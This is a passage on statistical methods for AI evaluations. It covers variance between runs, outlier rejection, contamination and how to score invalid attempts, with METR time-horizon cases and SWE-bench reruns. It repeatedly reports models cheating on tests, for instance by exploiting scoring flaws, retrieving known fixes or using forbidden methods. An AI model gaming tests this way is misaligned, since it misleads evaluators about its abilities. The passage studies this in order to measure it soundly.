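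On another task, about a staff grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0, 0.214 and 0.679. Shi and colleagues attribute such gaps to early choices, such as which application to open first or how long to keep trying an unfamiliar form. An agent that chooses badly may run out of steps before it can recover. They restored the software to the same state before each attempt, so changes left over from earlier attempts can't explain the gaps, but errors at the model's provider could. They picked these tasks to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common such large gaps are.

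Unstable tasks are common in results across a whole benchmark. In *AgentLens*, GLM-5.1's result changed between runs on half of the 32 scenarios. Its passes were distributed as follows.

| Passes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of scenarios | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

Grubbs's test, applied to each scenario separately, would delete the lone success in three scenarios and the lone failure in four. The average pass rate would hardly change, rising from 72.5% to 73.1%, because the deletions nearly cancel out. But measures of reliability and rare successes would be substantially wrong. The share of scenarios that the model appears to pass every time would rise from 47% to 59%, and the share that it appears to pass at least once would fall from 97% to 88%.

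Tasks also differ in how much their scores vary. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a Claude Sonnet model's results on 87 tasks, each run five times. The standard deviation was 0.007 for the median task but 0.350 for the quarter of tasks that varied. The model passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them every time. The average variance within a task was 0.040, equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.20. An evaluator who judged every task by that standard deviation would miss anomalies on the steady tasks and raise false alarms on the unstable ones.

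### What three runs can show

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in whole runs. In *When Elo Lies*, they ran five models three times each on the same eight contests from Codeforces, a programming contest website, and converted the results into Elo ratings, the kind used for chess players. MiniMax-M2's average ratings for the three runs were 1832, 1503 and 1483, while Kimi K2's stayed between 1919 and 1948.

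It is tempting to call 1832 the anomaly, because the other two ratings are only 20 points apart and it is 329 points from the nearer one. But two of any three scores will be closer together than either is to the third, unless the spacing is exactly even. If all three come from one normal distribution, the probability that one extreme is at least r times as far from the middle score as the other extreme is

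(6/π) × arctan(0.866/(r + 0.5))

with the angle in radians. In half of all such sets, one extreme is at least 2.7 times as far away as the other. For MiniMax-M2 the ratio is about 16, which occurs in roughly one set in ten. With five models in the study, there is about a 40% chance that at least one would show a pattern this lopsided even if nothing unusual had happened.

A lone odd score is even less informative if the model has two levels of performance. If it reaches each level half the time, three runs will split two to one in 75% of cases, and the single run will look like an outlier although it is as typical as the other two. Taking the median or averaging the two closest scores then reports whichever level happened to come up twice.

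The rating scale adds to the spread between runs. In one difficult contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, and its rating for that contest changed by 1,348 points. That one problem changes the average rating over eight contests by almost 170 points. An evaluator who sees a strange rating should therefore check the number of problems solved before suspecting a fault.

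Three runs can show that results vary widely, but not which result is wrong. Earlier or additional runs can help, though a rare level of performance may take many runs to appear. If a model performs at a second level in 10% of runs, three runs will miss that level 73% of the time, and an evaluator needs 46 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least twice.

### Two peaks across training runs

The clearest evidence of two-peaked scores comes from training a model many times, rather than testing one finished model many times. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and reset its last layers to random values. They then trained it further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They did this 80 times for each mixture, changing only the random seed, which sets those random values.

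When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training data, most of the 80 models scored near zero because they had not learned the answer format. At 10%, the models split into two groups, one still near zero and the other at or above 25%, the score from random guessing. Above 20%, all the models scored around 25% or higher.

Marking answers right or wrong can create an artificial gap, so Zhao and colleagues also examined a continuous measure of error. They used Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the data are from the closest distribution with a single peak, and still found two groups (p < 0.001).

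Related experiments on addition compared the mean with the mode, the most common level of performance. As the models grew larger, the mode jumped from failure to success, while the mean rose more gradually because the share of successful models increased steadily. A median would also jump once that share passed one half.

These results show how many repetitions it can take to recognise a second group of scores. If a tenth of 80 runs belong to a lower group, about eight low scores will appear together, but ten runs will typically include only one, which will look like an outlier. The results don't show that a finished model's scores have two peaks when an evaluator retests it.

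### Runs that share a fault

Independence can fail because several runs share a server, a provider or a grader. If each pair of runs has correlation ρ, the variance of the mean of n runs is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ten runs and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the variance of the mean score is 2.8 times what the usual formula gives. The ten runs are equivalent to only about 3.6 independent runs, and adding more runs under the same conditions cannot raise that number above five.

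Dependence between faults also undermines the median. Suppose the contamination fraction is 10%, so each run has a 10% chance of being faulty. If the faults are independent, five or more of ten runs will be faulty in about one batch in 600. If they instead come from outages that last all day, and the evaluator does all ten runs on the same day, one batch in ten will be entirely faulty.

Huber's model assumes that faults are independent, as Lerasle (2019) points out in *Selected topics on robust statistical learning theory*. Lerasle also describes a broader framework that divides the data into good and bad points and assumes nothing about the bad ones, which may depend on one another or on the good data. The median still works there if fewer than half the runs in a batch are bad. An evaluator therefore needs to know how many runs a fault could affect at once, as well as how often faults occur.

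### When most runs are contaminated

Suppose an AI model exploits a scoring flaw in six of ten runs and scores 90 in each, then scores 62, 62, 63 and 64 in the other four. The median is 90, so a rule based on distance from the median would flag the four valid runs. A mixture model would identify both groups, but an evaluator couldn't tell from the scores alone which group is valid, and would choose the wrong one by assuming that faults are rare.

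The bounds of Manski and Horowitz at least show the problem. If the observed pass rate is 50% and up to half of the attempts may be contaminated, the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Such high rates do occur. Luo and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 had cheated on 73% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks in one set of passes. A shared technical fault can be just as widespread. In *AgentLens*, Kimi K2.6 came last of 17 systems with a score of 28.1. In 17 of 21 reviews of its tool use, AI reviewers reported that tool arguments arrived wrapped in an extra layer of formatting. *AgentLens* attributes this to a bug at the provider, not to the model's coding ability.

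A median over those attempts would mostly reflect the bug. The model may be partly responsible, though, because according to 15 of the 21 reviews, it kept sending nearly identical requests after error messages had listed the missing fields. Excluding every affected attempt would hide that weakness.

### Faults that push scores one way

Much of the theory of robust estimation assumes that bad values fall equally on both sides of the true value, which is not true of crashes or cheating. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) notes that results for Huber's model often require symmetric contamination.

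Suppose three of ten runs crash and score 35, while the other seven score 62, 62, 63, 63, 64, 64 and 65, which average 63.3. A 20% trimmed mean drops two of the crashed runs and the two highest scores, but the third crashed run pulls the result down to 58.2. The median is 62.5, which is much better but still low. With many runs, the median would be 0.57 standard deviations below the centre of the uncrashed runs' scores if 30% of runs crashed, and 0.97 below if 40% did.

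If the evaluator knows that faults can only lower scores, the highest scores are the most trustworthy. Carpentier, Delattre and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating minimum effect with outlier selection*, study the reverse case, in which contamination can only raise values, such as when sensors measure a city's background pollution and local sources raise some of the readings. They prove that the best achievable error is smaller than in Huber's model once contamination is common enough. To achieve it, they use a quantile from the lower, less contaminated end of the data instead of the median, then correct for its distance from the centre.

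With small samples, a rough version of this idea is to take the highest score and subtract its expected distance above the centre of the sound scores. Suppose six of ten runs have crashed, the other four are sound, and the best score is 64. The evaluator knows from earlier work that sound scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.4. The best of four sound runs is on average 1.03 standard deviations above their centre, so the estimate is 64 − 1.4, or 62.6. An evaluator who wrongly believed that all ten runs were sound would subtract 1.54 standard deviations and get 61.8, so even that large mistake changes the estimate by less than a point.

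This is why one-sided contamination is still solvable when most runs are bad, whereas Huber's general problem is not. But extra runs reduce the error very slowly. When the contaminated share is fixed at more than half, Carpentier and colleagues' error bound for n runs shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log n), so going from ten runs to a million reduces it by only about 60%. The method also fails if the model cheats on a single run, because that run will probably have the highest score.

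Knowing whether faults raise or lower scores also narrows the bounds on a pass rate. With P = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the range was 0.44 to 0.56. It becomes 0.50 to 0.56 if contaminated attempts pass no more often than sound ones, and 0.44 to 0.50 if they pass no less often.

### Where the assumptions hold

A benchmark's percentage score is close to normally distributed if the benchmark has many independent borderline tasks, even though no single task's result is normally distributed. This is because the changes in those tasks' results partly cancel out.

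*HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests whether models can operate particle-physics software, shows this cancellation. Its developers ran ten model setups five times each under fixed conditions, and 49 of the 280 combinations of setup and task changed between pass and fail at least once. Yet the standard deviation of each setup's overall score averaged only 1.3 points on a 100-point scale, with a maximum of 2.8. The developers ran the models locally and used a deterministic grader, so these runs avoided several common sources of shared faults.

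Scores on larger benchmarks can vary even less between runs. *MemCode* (2026) reports six runs of GPT-4o-mini on 1,540 questions about long conversations. The best and worst runs differed by 0.84 points, or 13 questions. A score 20 points from the rest would stand out in such data, and Grubbs's test or a trimmed mean would behave much as theory predicts.

Whole-benchmark scores can be less stable than this. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tests how well agents diagnose software failures. With a weaker model, Luna, one agent scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three passes through the benchmark. With a stronger model, Sol, no agent's passes differed by more than 4.5 points. About a third of the cases had mixed results with Luna, but only 7 to 8% did with Sol.

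### Checks before choosing a method

The simplest check is to plot every run in the order it took place, marking the machine and provider. The plot makes it easy to see separate clusters, a gradual drift or a group of low scores from one afternoon, which a mean and standard deviation don't show. For pass-or-fail tasks, a count of how many tasks the model passed zero times, once, twice and so on serves the same purpose.

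Another quick check, from the Analytical Methods Committee, is to compare ordinary and robust estimates, here the mean and the median. In ten sound runs from a normal distribution, the two typically differ by about 0.2 standard deviations, or 0.3 points if the standard deviation is 1.4. In the running example they differ by 2.5 points, whether the tenth run scored 35 or 90. The standard deviation should be estimated from earlier runs or from the median absolute deviation. The check misses symmetric clusters, such as five runs at 50 and five at 63.

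A test for excess variance checks whether the runs differ by more than independent tasks could explain. On a benchmark of N pass-or-fail tasks with an average score of P, the standard deviation between runs can be at most about √(P(1 − P)/N) if the tasks are independent. For 500 tasks and a mean of 60%, that limit is 2.2 points. The nine ordinary runs have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, but including the run that scored 35% raises it to 8.9. The evaluator then divides the sum of squared deviations from the mean by the square of the limit. The result is about 148, far above the 5% critical value of 16.9 for ten runs, so the tasks did not fail independently.

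Task-level results allow a stricter test. If a model solves a task with probability p, three attempts will disagree with probability 3p(1 − p). Dividing the share of tasks with such disagreement (unstable tasks) by three estimates the average of p(1 − p), which replaces P(1 − P) in the formula. The percentages in *Free to Look, Free to Reason* fit a set of 90 cases, of which about a third were unstable with Luna. If the cases were independent, the standard deviation would be about 3.5 points, but the scores of 62, 69 and 76 have a standard deviation of 7. A spread that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. This was the widest of several sets of passes, so the result is a reason to check the logs for a shared cause but doesn't prove that there was one.

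None of these checks can detect a fault that affects every run equally. To look for one, the evaluator can repeat a few runs on another day, with a different machine or provider, and compare the two batches.

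## What value should a run known to be invalid receive?

Suppose a model attempts a task six times. It solves the task honestly once, fails honestly twice, and passes three times by cheating. The success rate is 17% if the evaluator counts the three cheating attempts as failures (1/6), 33% if the evaluator drops them (1/3), and 67% if the evaluator counts them as successes (4/6). Methods for spotting anomalous scores can't determine which rate to report, because the evaluator already knows what happened in every attempt.

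Nobody knows how the three attempts would have ended if the model had not cheated. If a share q of them would have succeeded, the honest success rate is

(1 + 3q)/6

Counting the cheating attempts as failures assumes that q is 0, so the model would never have solved the task honestly in those attempts. Counting them as successes assumes that q is 1, so it would always have done so. Dropping them assumes that q is 1/3, the success rate in the three honest attempts. The 17% and 67% are also the worst-case bounds, since q can't be below 0 or above 1.

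An evaluator who can't estimate q can still calculate how large q would have to be to change a conclusion. Medical statisticians call this a tipping-point analysis. If a rival model solves the task half the time, this model is better only if q is above 2/3. Someone who has read the transcripts may be able to judge whether a q that high is plausible.

### When dropping attempts is safe

Statisticians classify missing data by why they are missing, using distinctions Donald Rubin drew in 1976. Data are missing completely at random if every result is equally likely to be lost, as with a power cut. They are missing at random if the chance of loss depends only on facts the analyst has recorded, such as which task the model was attempting. They are missing not at random if that chance still depends on the lost result itself after the analyst accounts for those facts.

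Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at an easy task, which it would solve honestly 90% of the time, and 100 at a hard one, which it would solve honestly 10% of the time. It never cheats on the easy task but cheats in half of its attempts at the hard one, whether or not it could have solved it honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves 90 successes in 100 on the easy task and 5 in 50 on the hard one. Pooling these gives 95/150, or 63%, which is too high because the easy task now supplies two-thirds of the attempts. Averaging the two tasks' rates gives the correct 50%.

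If the model cheats only when it is stuck, averaging by task no longer works. All 50 cheating attempts at the hard task would have failed without cheating, so the other 50 contain all 10 successes. Dropping the cheating attempts raises the hard task's measured success rate from 10% to 20%, while counting them as failures gives the correct 10%. But if the model cheats because the shortcut is quicker, even on tasks it could easily solve, counting those attempts as failures makes it look much less capable than it is.

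### What clinical trials do after a disruption

Drug trials have a similar problem. A patient testing a painkiller may take a second painkiller, so the next day's pain score reflects both drugs. The ICH E9(R1) guideline, which an international council of drug regulators and manufacturers adopted in 2019, calls taking the second drug an intercurrent event. Intercurrent events happen after treatment starts and affect what later measurements mean or whether they exist. Under the guideline, researchers should decide what they want to estimate before they choose how to handle these events, and it describes five strategies.

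| Strategy | In the painkiller trial | In an evaluation with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the pain score as it stands | Count a pass as a pass, however the model got it |
| Composite | Count taking the second drug as a treatment failure | Count cheating as a failure |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the score without the second drug | Estimate the result without cheating |
| Principal stratum | Study only patients who would not take the second drug | Study only tasks on which the model would not cheat |
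| While on treatment | Use scores from before the second drug | Grade the work done before the cheating began |

The 17% measures how often the model delivers a legitimate solution, which is the figure a customer who would reject the cheating solutions needs. The 67% measures how often the model passes this test in this environment. Neither figure requires an assumption about q. The evaluator needs one only to estimate how often the model would have succeeded if it had worked honestly. Dropping the cheating attempts gives a sound estimate of that rate only if they resemble the honest ones.

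The cause of the disruption affects which question makes sense. Patients may stop taking a drug because a pandemic has closed the clinic or because the drug makes them ill. We can reasonably ask how they would have done if the clinic had stayed open, since future patients will rarely face a closure. Asking how they would have done without the side effects can make the drug look better than it is. A server crash resembles the closed clinic, whereas cheating is more like a side effect, because the model produced it.

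### Using the other runs to fill the gap

When one run out of ten is invalid, the other nine contain valid attempts at the same tasks. Suppose the invalid run scored 90% on 500 tasks but had internet access by mistake, and its transcripts show that the model cheated on 150 of the 450 tasks it passed. Counting those 150 as failures gives a score of 60%. Excluding them leaves 300 passes in 350 attempts, or 86%.

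In the other nine runs, the model solved those 150 tasks only 10% of the time. The evaluator can therefore expect about 15 honest successes among them, which brings the tenth run to 315 out of 500, or 63%, close to the average of the other nine. Dropping those tasks gave a much higher figure because the model had cheated mostly on tasks it could not solve.

Statisticians use the term "imputation" for filling a gap with an estimate. The 63% partly repeats information from the other nine runs, so the evaluator shouldn't count it as a full tenth run when calculating the standard error. The method also fails if the model cheats on the same tasks in every run.

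### How METR calculates a time horizon

Small changes in how evaluators score cheating can have large effects on a time horizon, because this measure converts success rates into task lengths. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying people to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then makes six independent attempts at each task, roughly 1,000 in all. METR checks them for cheating with AI models, keyword searches and human reviewers, and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

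P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works on them.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which implies a β of roughly 0.82. This slope is shallow enough that a fall of 7 percentage points in the success rate around the midpoint shortens the 50% horizon by more than a quarter.

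The curve also assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human takes to do it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty barely changed across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose almost linearly elsewhere. A few rescored attempts could therefore shift a horizon in that range a long way without much change in the model's ability.

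METR normally leaves failed human attempts out of its task times. But a person who gives up after five hours has shown that the task would take them longer than that, so ignoring the attempt can make the task look too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28 to 47%, while the time the horizons took to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

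### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used an automated monitor to check 385 attempts. The monitor flagged 27 as possible cheating, and human reviewers confirmed 14, fewer than 4% of all attempts. Counting those 14 as successes gave a time horizon of about 3 hours 48 minutes. Counting them as failures, METR's usual practice, cut it to about 2 hours 45 minutes and lowered the upper end of the 95% interval from 10 hours to 6.

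METR rescores an attempt only if the cheating is unambiguous and made the attempt look successful. It can ignore cheating that failed, since those attempts count as failures anyway. An evaluator who drops cheating attempts can't ignore failed cheating, because dropping only the cheating passes biases the result downwards. If one of the two failures in the six-attempt example had also involved cheating, dropping only the three cheating passes would still give 33%, but dropping all four cheating attempts would give 50%.

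METR also looked for failures caused by flawed tasks. Its staff read many failed attempts by an earlier version of the model and found seven problematic tasks. Some had ambiguous instructions, and others required tools that the agent lacked. Removing these tasks raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this procedure "highly biased" because it had investigated only failures.

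Such a review can make an estimate worse. Suppose a model solves 60% of sound tasks, and a benchmark has 80 sound tasks, 10 whose tests reject every correct solution, and 10 whose tests accept anything. The model scores 58%, from 48 sound tasks and the 10 that accept anything. A reviewer who reads only the failures finds and removes only the tasks whose tests reject correct solutions, which raises the score to 58/90, or 64%. The score goes from 2 points too low to 4 points too high. Removing both kinds of faulty task would give 60%.

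Removing the same seven tasks also raised the older GPT-5's horizon by about 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed. METR made broader changes to its tasks in January 2026, adding longer ones and removing flawed ones, according to *METR Time Horizons*. METR (2026) reported that the new estimates generally fell within its earlier confidence intervals.

METR wanted to know whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max might be dangerous, so the main risk was underestimating the model. METR therefore also calculated a deliberately generous estimate, counting the cheating attempts as successes and removing the seven tasks. This raised the estimate substantially, to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours, but METR still considered the result far from concerning.

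### GPT-5.6 Sol

The treatment mattered much more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June 2026. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. The model cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the tasks ruled out.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
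|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest. The interval from 5 to 40 hours describes the uncertainty only if cheating attempts should count as failures, and it contains neither of the other two estimates.

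Dropping the cheating attempts left several informative long tasks with no data. Each task had six attempts, and a flaw that the model can exploit in one is usually present in the other five, so cheating is likely to remove all six together. If the model cheated independently in half of its attempts, only 1.6% of tasks would lose all their data. The full set of 228 tasks included only five that take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

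Without the long tasks, the estimate depends on extending the curve beyond the remaining data. Suppose only one-hour and four-hour tasks remain, with 20 attempts at each length, and the model succeeds in 18 of the one-hour attempts. If it succeeds in 15 of the four-hour attempts, the fitted curve crosses 50% at 16 hours. With 16 successes it crosses at 43 hours, and with 17 at about 720 hours. One more success can therefore multiply the estimate many times, which is how an interval can run from 13 to 11,400 hours.

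The same problem can arise without cheating. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs tasks a model fails as well as easier ones it solves. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and the interval around its 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks, and the estimates of 71 and 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol are far above that limit.

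Counting the attempts as failures gives every task a result, but it assumes that honest attempts would also have failed. If the model could have solved some of the long tasks honestly, 11.3 hours is too low. METR therefore relied on other evidence, including the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI, the model's developer, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

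### METR's newer measurements

METR published its next major update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results for public models, with robustness checks and diagnostics for the time horizons. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

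Longer tasks give the curve more data where GPT-5.6 Sol had almost none. Evaluators still have to decide how to score cheating, and a model that cheats in every attempt at the new tasks would leave those without valid data too.

The choice affects some models' scores more than others. On a fixed set of attempts, counting cheating passes as successes instead of failures raises the success rate by exactly the share of attempts that passed by cheating. In December 2026, TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reported cheating rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to double figures for several other models on a test designed to tempt them. At 0.8%, the choice would barely change the success rate, but it could change a time horizon more if the cheating fell on a few long tasks.

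### Repairing the test and running it again

Once the evaluator has removed the flaw that allows the shortcut, a rerun can measure how the model does without it, so the evaluator doesn't have to assume a value for q. If the flaw is still there, rerunning each cheating attempt until the model works honestly only adds more honest attempts under the old conditions. Their success rate is, on average, the same as the rate after dropping the cheating attempts, so the bias remains.

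In the stricter environment Jain built for SWE-bench Pro, agents had no git history and could reach only sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8 Max scored 73.0% there, down from 87.1%.

That result lets us compare the three treatments with an actual rerun. Retrieved fixes had supplied about 55 of the original 87 points.

| Treatment of the retrieved fixes | Score |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 32% |
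| Drop those passes | 71% |
| Count as successes | 87% |
| Rerun in the stricter environment | 73% |

Dropping the runs with retrieved fixes gave a score within 2 points of the rerun, while counting them as failures gave one 41 points too low. Anthropic's rerun of 11 BrowseComp problems also suggests that counting invalid runs as failures is too harsh, since the agents still solved eight, though with so few problems the true success rate could be anywhere from 39% to 94%.

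In both cases the models were good at most of the tasks without the shortcut, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure was a harsh assumption. METR's longest tasks may be different, because models are much less likely to solve them honestly. The agreement between dropping and rerunning was partly luck. The 71% figure excludes only the successful attempts that retrieved a fix, and it would be higher if it also excluded the failed attempts that retrieved one.

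A rerun can change the ranking of models as well as their scores. Jain also tested 18 combinations of model and reasoning effort on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark covering several programming languages. In the stricter environment, Cursor's Composer 2.5 dropped from 79.2% to 71.6% and fell from ninth place to last. Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort lost only 0.3 points and rose from fifteenth to eighth. Cursor has a commercial interest in such comparisons and prefers its own benchmark, but this result was unfavorable to its own model.

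The stricter environment may also have changed the task. Programmers normally read documentation online and look through a project's history, and some evaluations are meant to test how well agents use such sources. Blocking them removes legitimate help along with the answers, so part of the 14-point fall may not reflect cheating. Jain accepts that broad access can be part of the task and recommends designing the environment around the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure. An evaluator could block only the pages that contain the fix, but would have to find every copy.

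The size of the gap also depends on the instructions. Jain found that attempts to cheat became more common when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. Sealing off the answers also does not stop a model from realising that it is taking a test, which may change how it behaves. The 73.0% was therefore measured under one set of conditions, though it relies on weaker assumptions than any of the three ways of rescoring the old attempts.

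If only a few tasks have a flaw, rerunning those tasks takes less compute than repeating the whole benchmark. The evaluator should rerun every attempt at them, including the failures. If the evaluator reruns only the attempts that passed by cheating, the model gets a second try at those but not at its failures, and the task's final score mixes results from the old and new environments.

### Reporting exclusions

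Official guidance covers record-keeping in more detail than how to score invalid attempts. The July 2026 best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators who find a problem to document it, assess whether to rerun the affected parts, and record any mitigations. It doesn't specify whether to count a cheating attempt as a failure, count it as a success or drop it. Its formal scope excludes agentic evaluations, where much of the known cheating has occurred, but it says many of its practices apply to them.

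The document also advises evaluators to keep full logs, including those of any AI grader, with the model version, provider, code version and settings. It recommends labelling each log as a debugging run, a development run or the final test, so that a reader can check whether an evaluator has reclassified a disappointing final run as debugging. The document's glossary describes preregistration, in which evaluators agree on their objectives and methods before they collect data, as best practice. A preregistered plan could state how the evaluator will score cheating.

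NIST describes its draft AI 800-2 as preliminary, voluntary practices, with one section on analysing and reporting results. The announcement contains no rule for exclusions, and NIST asked readers to identify important practices missing from the draft.

Clinical trials have more specific reporting conventions. The CONSORT guidelines ask researchers to report how many participants they excluded from each group after assigning treatments, and why. ICH E9(R1) also calls for sensitivity analyses, which repeat the calculation under different assumptions. An evaluator following both would report how many attempts the model made, how many the reviewers flagged and confirmed as invalid, and the result under each way of scoring the invalid attempts. For the six attempts, the evaluator could report that three passed by cheating and that the main result of 17% counts them as failures, while excluding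 them gives 33% and counting them as passes gives 67%.

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol does much of this. It gives all three estimates, identifies counting cheating as failure as the standard method, and explains that dropping the cheating attempts left some tasks with no data. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication because METR had received confidential information, but METR says it did not change its conclusions in response to their review. A report on a benchmark with long tasks should also state how many honest attempts remain at each task length, because the total number of exclusions can hide the loss of nearly all the data on the longest tasks.
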